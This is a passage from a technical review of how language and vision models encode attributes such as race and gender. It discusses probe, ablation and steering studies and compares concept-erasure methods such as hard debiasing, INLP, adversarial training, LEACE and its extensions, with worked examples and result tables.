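They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. The first ranking used |w·d|, the alignment between the probe's weights w and a feature's direction d. The second used the gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes when the feature's strength changes slightly. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. Across all the features, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.10.

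Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Features that only the probe favoured flipped 6%, and random features 1%. The 27% comes from ablating 54 shared features, however. With sixteen features in every set, averaged over five runs, the differences were smaller:

| Sixteen features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's own score |
|---|---|---|
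| Best by probe weight and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

When Tiwari and colleagues built the rankings on half the statements and tested on the other half, ablating shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and ablating probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The gap had narrowed but remained. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the ablations probably had not simply broken it.

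The study's title overstates its results. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use what this probe detects. But it is a mistake to identify the important features from the probe's weights, because the probe's score is roughly the sum of f·(w·d) over all features, and a feature with a large weight contributes nothing on inputs where it is inactive. The best set in the table took activity into account, and removing sixteen of its features had nearly as much effect as removing the whole direction.

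The flips did not make the model more honest. In one run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Ablating more features also did not always flip more answers. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and dropped to 10% with 126, because ablating the last ones pushed answers back toward the original. A developer who ablates a large set and finds little change should therefore also try smaller sets.

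*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found a similar mismatch for race. The researchers asked three open models to infer a patient's race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers located neurons associated with explicit racial terms and others associated with indirect cues such as "Vietnam", then reversed and amplified their activity. In Llama, the indirect neurons for Asian patients were more active than the explicit ones, but reversing the explicit ones corrected more errors. A fivefold reversal corrected about 80% of the misclassified cases they tested in Llama and all of them in Qwen2.5-7B. At twentyfold, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable. Since the models were asked only to name a race, the experiment does not show whether the same neurons would affect a diagnosis.

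### Attributes that models encode but barely use

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) compared two cues to a user's gender, writing style and name. They used GPT-4 to rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with more of the features that linguists have found to be more common in women's writing (hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and uses of "we") and one with fewer. Four models tended to give plainer responses to the requests with more of these features, especially for emails and job applications. The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name. The name had no significant effect on the length, complexity or style of the responses.

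Probes on Llama-3.2-3B recovered the writing style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. The name had no effect on responses in the name experiment, but those responses apparently came from GPT-4, so the results don't show that a single model encodes the name's gender without using it. Van Koevering and Field swapped activations only for style. Those swaps changed Llama's output a great deal at every layer, which is unsurprising when the wording differs throughout the prompt.

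One possible explanation is that models treat writing style as a proxy for gender. The lack of a response to names counts against this, because a model that adapted its responses to the user's gender would presumably respond to names too. The model may instead give plainer answers to hedged requests, whoever writes them. That could still disadvantage women, but removing gender from the representation would not help them.

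In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) argue that fair outputs can hide a dangerous bias. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, each with one typically White name and one typically Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name.

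Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the model's average activation for White names from its average for Black names at each layer. The length of this difference grew from near 0 to about 1,200, then fell to about 8 in the last layer. They then added multiples of the difference to the activations of 32 approved applicants with White names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost every approval into a denial. Subtracting multiples of the difference from the activations of denied applicants with Black names had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, decisions on applicants with Black names were easier to flip than those on applicants with White names.

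This shows that the difference can change decisions when amplified, but not that the model uses it. At both layers where the researchers compared the two, the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 produces a push of roughly 40% of their size. The smallest push they tried was five times the natural one. Changing the name produces the difference at its natural size, and in the 1,500 pairs that change had almost no effect on approvals.

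The placebo test used differences between names of the same race, and these flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. A random direction of equal length would have been a fairer control.

Their experiments with prompts are better evidence that the encoded information matters. In one prompt, they told the model to consider the name and region as signs of "social credibility". It then approved 37.6% of White names and 10.0% of Black names on 500 new pairs, although nobody had edited its activations. Whether a model uses an encoded attribute can therefore depend on the prompt, so a test under one prompt does not show whether the model uses the attribute under another.

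Some applications need a model to use an attribute. For example, researchers who simulate survey respondents with language models want a simulated Democrat to answer differently from a simulated Republican. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested Mistral-7B on 169 groups, each combining two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu. Robbani asked whether the model encodes these identities, whether it uses them, and whether its representation of them is faithful, meaning that groups with similar answers in real Pew surveys lie close together.

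At the best places in the model, the correlation between real and internal distances reached 0.63, after a correction for searching more than a thousand places. The model's answers hardly reflected this correlation. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their total error. On one question, the actual answers of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differ by 11 points, but the model's answers for them differed by 1.7.

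Robbani then swapped activations between groups, one layer at a time. The clearest effect (p = 0.002) was for combinations of race and political ideology, which had one of the least faithful maps, at 0.30. Combinations of age and party had the most faithful map, at 0.63, but showed no effect that survived correction for multiple tests. The swaps covered one model and only twelve pairs of groups for each combination, so they could easily have missed small effects. Even so, an accurate internal representation of a group is weak evidence that the representation affects the model's output.

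### Chest X-rays and the patient's race

A patient's race in chest X-rays is a well-known example of an attribute that models encode and may or may not use. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) recount the history of this research in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can identify race from an X-ray with high accuracy, although radiologists cannot. Another team later did this using only the distribution of grey levels, without any anatomy. These results raised the fear that a diagnostic model might use race as a shortcut and systematically misdiagnose some groups.

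In 2023, Glocker and colleagues found small differences between racial groups in the representations of models trained to detect disease, after allowing for confounders. But these models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose had apparently added little to that encoding. An earlier finding that models underdiagnose Black patients also tended to disappear once the researchers controlled for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

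A model that detects race from X-rays may be relying partly on how the hospital took the images. Sutariya and Petersen cite work in which the patient's position contributed heavily to race detection. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a tool that describes the differences between two sets of X-rays in words. For images that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian, the differences it described were mainly non-biological confounders.

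Sutariya and Petersen then tried to reduce the encoding of race by changing the images. They trained a diagnostic model on X-rays from one hospital, froze it, and trained a probe to predict race from its features. They measured the AUROC of both on X-rays from a second hospital.

| Treatment of the image | Recovery of race | Diagnosis | Average gap in diagnosis between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
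| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjusted | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

They recommend cropping because it weakened the encoding of race with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. But the table gives little reason to think that the encoding caused the gap. Masking removed the most racial information and left the gap unchanged, while adjusting the contrast removed none and narrowed the gap slightly. At the first hospital, cropping widened the gap a little, from 0.033 to 0.035.

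The largest recent comparison, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. No model at either hospital showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones within each group. But when every group had the same cut-off for a positive result, false-positive rates differed significantly between races in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

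A model would produce this pattern if it added a constant to the scores of one group. The order of patients within the group would stay the same, but more of them would cross the cut-off. A model that used race as a shortcut could do this, so equal AUROC does not rule out such a shortcut. But the scores could also shift because the groups differ in age, in other illnesses or in how the hospital took the image. Comparing only patients of similar age, at the same hospital and with the same X-ray view, still left a significant gap in 88 of the 117 models. The gap also appeared with an image encoder that had random weights, so it can arise even when the encoder has learned nothing about race.

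Lotfinia and colleagues caution that a significant difference does not establish its cause. Their tests could also have missed moderate differences in AUROC, because a typical model needed a gap of 0.065 to 0.082 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests.

Neither they nor Sutariya and Petersen altered a model's internal representation of race. Swapping activations is difficult here because nobody can produce a second X-ray of the same lungs that differs only in the patient's race. Removing the directions that encode race from the frozen features is more practical. A developer could check whether this shrinks the gap in false alarms more than removing the same number of random directions does.

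## Erasing a bias from the representation

A developer who finds that an encoded attribute drives a bias can remove the attribute permanently, by placing a fixed transformation between the representation and whatever reads it. Researchers call this erasure. The argument for it is that nothing computed from a representation can contain more information about an attribute than the representation does. For a representation h, a readout f and an attribute z, this rule, known as the data processing inequality, is

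I(f(h); z) ≤ I(h; z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If h reveals nothing about z, neither can any output computed from h. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, point out that a developer can therefore limit a model's use of a concept without retraining the model or inspecting its weights.

The rule also covers readouts that nobody has built yet. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider hospitals that share vectors computed from X-rays, instead of the images, so that others can train diagnostic models. A hospital can't supervise all those models, but it can erase an attribute before releasing the vectors. A fix that leaves the attribute in the vectors would have to be repeated for every new readout.

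In practice, most methods remove only part of the information, so the guarantee they offer is narrower than this argument suggests.

### Projecting out a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. In an embedding trained on Google News, the difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". Their method, hard debiasing, has three steps:

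1. Find the gender direction. Subtract the vectors in ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and compute the direction g, of length 1, that accounts for most of the variation among the differences.
2. Neutralise. For each word that isn't gendered by definition, replace its vector w with w − (w·g)g, then rescale the result to length 1.
3. Equalise. Give the words in a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same vector apart from gender. If ν is the pair's average without its component along g, the new vectors are ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²)·g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²)·g.

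Afterwards, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". Words like "brother" keep their gender. The researchers chose 218 of these words with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. Equalising can also remove a useful distinction, since "grandfather" has a legal meaning, as in "to grandfather a regulation", that "grandmother" lacks.

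American crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she is to he" analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy stayed almost the same.

However, a few directions chosen by hand miss much of the gender information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) took the words in another embedding that leaned most strongly towards "he" or "she" and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its accuracy was 100% at first, and still 80.7% after they removed ten directions defined by pairs like those above. Removing ten directions learned from the data lowered it to 54.4%.

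### Repeated projection against fresh probes

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) learned those directions through the same loop of probing and projecting that amnesic probing uses as a test. Its goal is **linear guardedness**, which means that no linear predictor recovers the attribute better than a constant guess. On the word vectors, 35 rounds reduced the classifier's accuracy to 49.3%.

To correct a trained classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues freeze everything up to the last layer, apply INLP to the features there, and retrain the last layer. They tested this on 393,423 online biographies, with a classifier that had to identify each person's profession from 28 options. To measure bias, they took the gap between the shares of men and women labelled correctly in each profession, then calculated the root mean square of the 28 gaps. With features from BERT, INLP reduced this figure from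 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

They trained each probe on the members of a single, randomly chosen profession. Even if no linear classifier can predict gender across the whole dataset, it can still be decodable among nurses, so probing one profession at a time tests the comparison that matters for fairness within that profession.

Repeated projection can destroy information that the task needs. In the earlier worked example, the model represents an applicant of quality s and group z as x1 = s − 2z and x2 = z. If quality doesn't depend on group, a least-squares probe for the group relies entirely on x2. Projecting out x2 leaves x1, which is still two points lower on average for group 1 and so predicts the group. The second round then removes x1, and with it all remaining information about the applicant's quality. A real representation has hundreds of dimensions,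 so the loss is rarely total, but each round also deletes anything else that varies along the removed direction.

### Adversarial training

Projection edits features that a network has already learned. Adversarial training instead changes the network so that it doesn't produce the unwanted information. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a predictor together with an adversary, a second network that tries to work out the protected attribute. In the version that Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested, the adversary reads the representation h(x) and minimises its own error, while the encoder h and the classifier c minimise

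(error of c on the task) − λ·(error of the adversary on the attribute)

A gradient-reversal layer can be placed between the encoder and an adversary trained to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The layer passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so each encoder update that would have helped the adversary instead makes the encoder's output less informative about the attribute.

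Elazar and Goldberg trained text encoders on tweets, balancing both labels so that guessing would be right half the time. The adversaries' accuracy ended up at about 50%, which looks like complete removal of the attribute. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary and adversarial |
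|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the first row, the attacker reached 56.0% where the adversary had reached 49.0%, although both had the same architecture and used the same tweets. Another attacker reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the training. An adversary's chance-level accuracy therefore shows only that this particular adversary has failed at this point in its training. Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the bias completely.

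*Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) found that adversarial training hid gender better than projecting out a single direction, but it tested only 1,312 words from one short book. Adversarial training also requires access to the training process, which a developer using someone else's frozen model doesn't have.

### LEACE: one projection with a guarantee

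LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves linear guardedness in a single step, without training probes. It relies on Belrose and colleagues' proof that a representation linearly guards an attribute if and only if every group has the same mean vector.

Equal means are enough because a linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean. Under a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise, scattering predictions around their average can't reduce the expected loss, so the predictor does no better than if every member of the group sat exactly at the mean. When all the groups share one mean, it therefore can't beat a constant guess. A predictor can beat the constant guess if the means differ, by putting a small weight on the difference. The means are equal exactly when the attribute has zero covariance with every feature.

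For an attribute with two values, a single projection along the difference between the group means is enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues applied one to word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). It removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

Many transformations make the means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least:

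r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x])

From right to left, the formula does the following:

1. It subtracts the average representation, E[x].
2. It multiplies by W, the inverse square root of the features' covariance matrix. This step, called whitening, rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and no two features correlate.
3. It applies P, which keeps only the part that covaries with the attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, this is a single direction.
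4. It converts that part back to the original scale with W⁺, which reverses the whitening, and subtracts it from x.

Whitening makes the change as small as possible. Each original feature is a weighted sum of the whitened ones. Only one whitened direction covaries with the attribute, so its contribution must be removed, but the others can stay unchanged. Since whitened features are uncorrelated, no combination of the others can replace the missing one, and altering them would only add to the squared error. This holds for every original feature separately, so LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change however one weights the features.

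For a yes-or-no attribute, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − Δ·(ẑ − p) / R²

Here Δ is the mean of group 1 minus the mean of group 0, p is the share of examples in group 1, ẑ is the estimate of the attribute from a linear regression on x, and R² is the share of the attribute's variance that the regression explains.

On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the erased features, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. Equal means across the whole dataset don't guarantee equal treatment within each profession, and a refitted classifier can use the differences that remain.

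Groups with equal means can still differ in other ways, such as spread, which a nonlinear readout could detect. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) aim to guard against nonlinear readouts as well. Their network learns to reconstruct the representation from a code that is statistically independent of the attribute, but the full guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and perfect independence.

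### LEACE on the worked example

Suppose half the applicants belong to each group and true quality s is independent of the group z. Group 1 averages two points lower on x1 and one point higher on x2, so Δ = (−2, 1). The regression can read the group straight from x2, so ẑ = z and R² = 1. With p = ½, LEACE gives

r(x) = (s − 2z, z) − (−2, 1)·(z − ½) = (s − 1, ½)

The first feature is now true quality minus a constant, and the second is the same for everyone. The two applicants of quality 7, at (7, 0) and (5, 1), both move to (6, ½). Dropping x2 would have left them at 7 and 5. LEACE does better because it uses x2 to correct x1 before it removes the group information.

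An ordinary perpendicular projection along Δ also equalises the means, but it changes the representation more than LEACE does. Relative to the average applicant, it turns a one-point difference in quality into (0.2, 0.4), whereas LEACE turns it into (1, 0). A readout that takes quality from x1 would therefore get only a fifth of the difference. The mean squared change is 1.25 for LEACE and 1.25 + 0.8·Var(s) for the perpendicular projection. The difference can be large in real models whose later layers stay fixed. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while a perpendicular method called SAL raised it to 3.24.

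This success depends on the groups being equally good on average. Now suppose that group 1 is truly one point better, so that s = q + z, where q has the same distribution in both groups. The test still runs two points low for group 1, which makes x1 = q − z. The average scores now differ by only one point, so Δ = (−1, 1), and

r(x) = (q − z, z) − (−1, 1)·(z − ½) = (q − ½, ½)

LEACE leaves only q, which equals s − z, so it has deleted the real one-point advantage of group 1. Take two applicants of quality 7 again. Erasure moves the one in group 0 from (7, 0) to (6.5, ½) and the one in group 1 from (5, 1) to (5.5, ½). Group 1 is still marked one point low, and no readout can now correct this, because the second feature no longer shows who belongs to which group. Before erasure, the readout x1 + 2·x2 would have given both applicants 7.

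More generally, if group 1 is better by g points, LEACE leaves equally good applicants g points apart. At g = 2, the real advantage cancels the distortion, so both groups have the same average score. LEACE therefore leaves x1 unchanged, and the whole two-point error remains. The group means mix the real difference with the distortion, and the formula can't separate them.

### Protecting what the task needs

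Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, extend LEACE to protect the task. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), looks for a projection P that satisfies two conditions:

PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy

Here Σxz is the covariance of the features with the attribute, and Σxy is their covariance with the task label. The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second preserves the features' linear relationship to the task. Among the projections that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representation least. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains that preserving only the size of Σxy would be a weaker condition, because its direction could still change.

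SPLINCE is useful mainly when the readout stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions once the developer retrains a linear readout without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same directions, so their predictions can differ only if the developer keeps the readout frozen or retrains it with regularisation.

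For the same reason, SPLINCE can't recover the lost point in the example. Any projection that deletes (−1, 1) leaves only multiples of x1 + x2, which equals s − z. To keep the real difference, the developer has to delete a different direction.

He and colleagues do this with TC-LEACE, which equalises the group means within each task label. In the worked example, equally good applicants from different groups differ by (−2, 1), whatever the real gap between the groups. Deleting that direction leaves only multiples of x1 + 2·x2, which is s. But the developer must know the true quality of the applicants used for fitting, and past hiring decisions are a poor substitute if they were biased.

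He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. The condition appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so a detector that works equally well in both groups must give higher average scores to patients with tubes. LEACE prevents linear detectors from doing this. The AUROC of a linear detector fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE, but only to 0.865 after TC-LEACE. The drawback of TC-LEACE is that anyone who can infer the diagnosis can still make a good guess about the tube. On 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, TC-LEACE helped the task only when the two attributes were strongly associated.

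### Choosing the layer, the labels and the data

A linear guarantee is most useful just before a linear readout, because nonlinear layers may recover some of the remaining bias information. Erasing at several layers requires fitting the erasure at each layer in order, because each erasure changes the activations that reach the next layer.

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to erase from. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic test for parts of speech on BERT, one layer at a time. Erasure with LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11, although probes decode parts of speech best from earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions while LEACE removed 17, so a large part of INLP's effect may have come from removing unrelated information.

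Fitting LEACE requires a label for the attribute on every example, but the developer can then apply the fitted formula to a new applicant's representation without anyone recording the applicant's group. This makes it easier to comply with the deletion rule in Article 4a. Fitting TC-LEACE also requires task labels and enough examples of every combination of task label and group. In the X-ray study, only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube but no pneumothorax, so TC-LEACE's estimate for patients without the condition was imprecise.

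The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used for fitting. A linear probe trained and tested on those data will score an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, so that result is no evidence that the erasure works on anyone else. On new data the estimated means are slightly wrong, and some of the difference between the groups survives. He and colleagues estimate the squared distance left between the group means, in whitened units, as roughly

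(d − 1) / (n·p·(1 − p))

for d dimensions and n fitting examples, of which a share p belong to group 1. With 768 dimensions and balanced groups, a linear attacker who knew the leftover direction could reach an AUROC of about 0.65 if the developer had fitted LEACE on 10,000 examples, and about 0.55 with 100,000. A real attacker has to estimate that direction and will usually do worse. On new CelebA faces, linear attackers reached 0.54 to 0.55. If group 1 makes up only 1% of the examples, the developer needs about 25 times as many for the same precision. These estimates also assume that the new data come from the same population as the fitting data.

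## What erasure leaves behind and what it costs

Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, makes a neutral word such as "nurse" exactly as close to "he" as to "she". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of the gender information survives. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly towards "he" in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most strongly towards "she", leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm split the debiased vectors into two groups without using any gender labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

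They also trained a nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine, on 1,000 words with a strong gender leaning and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original leaning of 88.9% of them, down from 98.3% before debiasing. A second embedding, trained from scratch to concentrate gender in one coordinate that users can drop, did no better overall. Its clusters matched gender 85.6% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy was 96.5%.

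Removing one direction has this result because it barely changes the distances between words. Suppose two word vectors w and v have length 1 and components a and b along the gender direction. Removing that direction and rescaling changes their similarity from w·v to

(w·v − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Erasure removes each word's own leaning but leaves its neighbours much the same. Two words with a similarity of 0.5 that both lean 0.2 towards "she" end up with a similarity of 0.48, or 0.56 if they lean 0.2 in opposite directions. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across a list of professions, Gonen and Goldberg found that the correlation between a word's original leaning and the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 after erasure.

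A résumé classifier that uses debiased vectors could still learn from past decisions to favour some male-leaning words and then extend that preference to similar words, without ever using "he" or "she".

However, part of what survives may be topic rather than gender. The strongly male-leaning words include "rookie", "journeyman" and "training camp", and the female-leaning ones include "bra" and "breastfeeding". An embedding that encoded only topics would also separate sport from clothing and childcare. Removing the last traces of gender from such words would therefore also remove some of their meaning.

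### Linear readouts with several classes

LEACE goes further than hard debiasing, since after it no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at the attribute. The decisions of a linear readout can still reveal the attribute in some cases. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that yes-or-no decisions reveal little about it under certain assumptions, but that decisions among more classes can reveal it completely.

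A yes-or-no decision can serve as a guess about which group someone belongs to. Suppose the two groups are equally large and a readout accepts 60% of one and 50% of the other. Guessing that everyone it accepts belongs to the first group, and everyone else to the second, is right 55% of the time. So if no linear classifier can identify the group with more than 55% accuracy, the acceptance rates can't differ by more than ten percentage points.

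This bound depends on accuracy, which LEACE doesn't control. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a score of 0, while nine in ten members of group 1 score −1 and the rest score 9. Both groups average 0, so the attribute is linearly guarded. A cut-off of −0.5 still accepts everyone in group 0 and only a tenth of group 1. After erasure, a developer should check the acceptance rates as well as the group means.

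With more classes, the attribute can leak even more easily. Place half of group 1 in the upper right quarter of a plane and half in the lower left, and divide group 0 between the other two quarters. Both groups have the same mean, so the attribute is again linearly guarded. Now add a readout with four classes and the weights

(1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1)

that picks the class with the highest score. Each score is a linear function of the input, but picking the highest is a nonlinear step. The chosen class identifies the quarter, and the quarter identifies the group.

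Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such readouts. They erased gender from BERT's features for the online biographies with a linear method called RLACE, then trained readouts whose predicted classes would reveal as much about gender as possible. With four to eight classes, the predicted class alone revealed almost all of the gender information. This result is a worst case, because these readouts were built to leak. Ordinary readouts that distinguished two professions leaked much less. But a language model predicts each word from a vocabulary of many thousands, so having a linear last layer doesn't prevent it from leaking erased information.

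### Nonlinear erasure and its price

A stricter approach is to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, so that no classifier of any kind can recover it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, do this with a measure of dependence called HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion). It compares two tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs. K contains the similarities between their representations, and L contains the similarities between their attribute labels:

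HSIC = trace(K·H·L·H) / n²

Here n is the number of inputs, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when inputs with the same attribute have similar representations. With a suitable similarity measure and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps. First, a small network transforms the representation to lower its HSIC with the attribute while keeping its HSIC high with the original representation and with the task labels, if the developer has them. Second, an eigenvalue calculation finds functions of the transformed representation that retain the most useful information without covarying with the attribute. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. Because the erasure is gradual, the researchers could plot task accuracy against how well the attribute could be recovered at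 each stage.

On three text datasets, the best earlier method left the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Obliviator brought its predictability down to about chance, but the amount of useful information lost varied widely. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues erased race, as indicated by dialect, from representations of tweets and measured how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix.

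| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | With race recovery reduced to 65% | With race recovery reduced to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowered accuracy by less than one point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and by nearly 15 points in the most skewed data. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence. However, even with a perfect estimate, erasure would still reduce accuracy. In data with the 80% mix and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, 80% of tweets in one dialect are happy, compared with 20% in the other. Predictions that are independent of dialect must label the same share of tweets in each dialect as happy, so they can be right at most 70%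 of the time, however good the representation is.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. On the biographies, with profession labels available, erasing gender from the features of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reduced profession accuracy only slightly, much less than with BERT. Some of the loss therefore comes from how a particular model mixes gender with profession, rather than from a real link between the two. The last part of the erasure also takes the longest. On BERT's features, without profession labels, it took 22 seconds to reduce the accuracy of recovering gender from 99% to 70%, but 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance.

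Obliviator has no proof that its training will reach independence. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* does have a guarantee, under ideal conditions. An encoder turns the representation x into a code z. A decoder then receives z together with the attribute label c and has to rebuild x. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ·HSIC(z, c)

Because the decoder gets the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. If z is independent of c, the information that the code keeps about x is

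I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c)

where H is the uncertainty about x that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The data fix the first term, and perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero. The code then retains as much about x as any code that is independent of the attribute could.

Simai and colleagues tested this on the biographies with BERT, using a method that doesn't need profession labels. When a probe could identify gender only about 56% of the time, close to chance, their code still allowed 74% accuracy in predicting profession. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator allowed 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

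Training may not produce a code that meets both conditions, and the guarantee also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by generating artificial data from three hidden quantities and making the attribute depend increasingly on one of them. Probes for the attribute stayed at chance throughout. The code kept the two unrelated quantities almost perfectly but gradually lost the one tied to the attribute. If that quantity were an applicant's skill, erasure would have removed some of the information about it.

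Returning an erased representation to a language model can do far more damage. To make Qwen2.5-7B's text less toxic, the researchers replaced its final-layer activations at every step with versions rebuilt from a 512-number code. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations without changing the toxicity label did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. A larger code, trained on more positions in the text, reduced perplexity to 10.9.

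### When the task and the attribute are associated

In the chest X-ray example, anyone who learns that a patient has a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can make a good guess about whether the patient has a chest tube. He and colleagues call this imputation. They distinguish it from **conditional leakage**, which is what a representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital that shares vectors for diagnosing pneumothorax has to accept the imputation, so it should judge an erasure by the conditional leakage.

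LEACE doesn't distinguish between the two. When the task and the attribute are associated, He and colleagues prove that a representation linearly guarded both overall and within each task class keeps no linear signal for the task.

The proof is short. Let β be the share of patients with a tube who have a pneumothorax, minus the same share among patients without a tube. In the X-rays, β is 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. Take a linear detector whose average score is g1 for patients with a pneumothorax and g0 for patients without one, regardless of whether they have a tube. This is what guardedness within each diagnosis requires. The average score is then g0 + 0.88·(g1 − g0) for all patients with a tube and g0 + 0.11·(g1 − g0) for all patients without. The difference is

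β·(g1 − g0)

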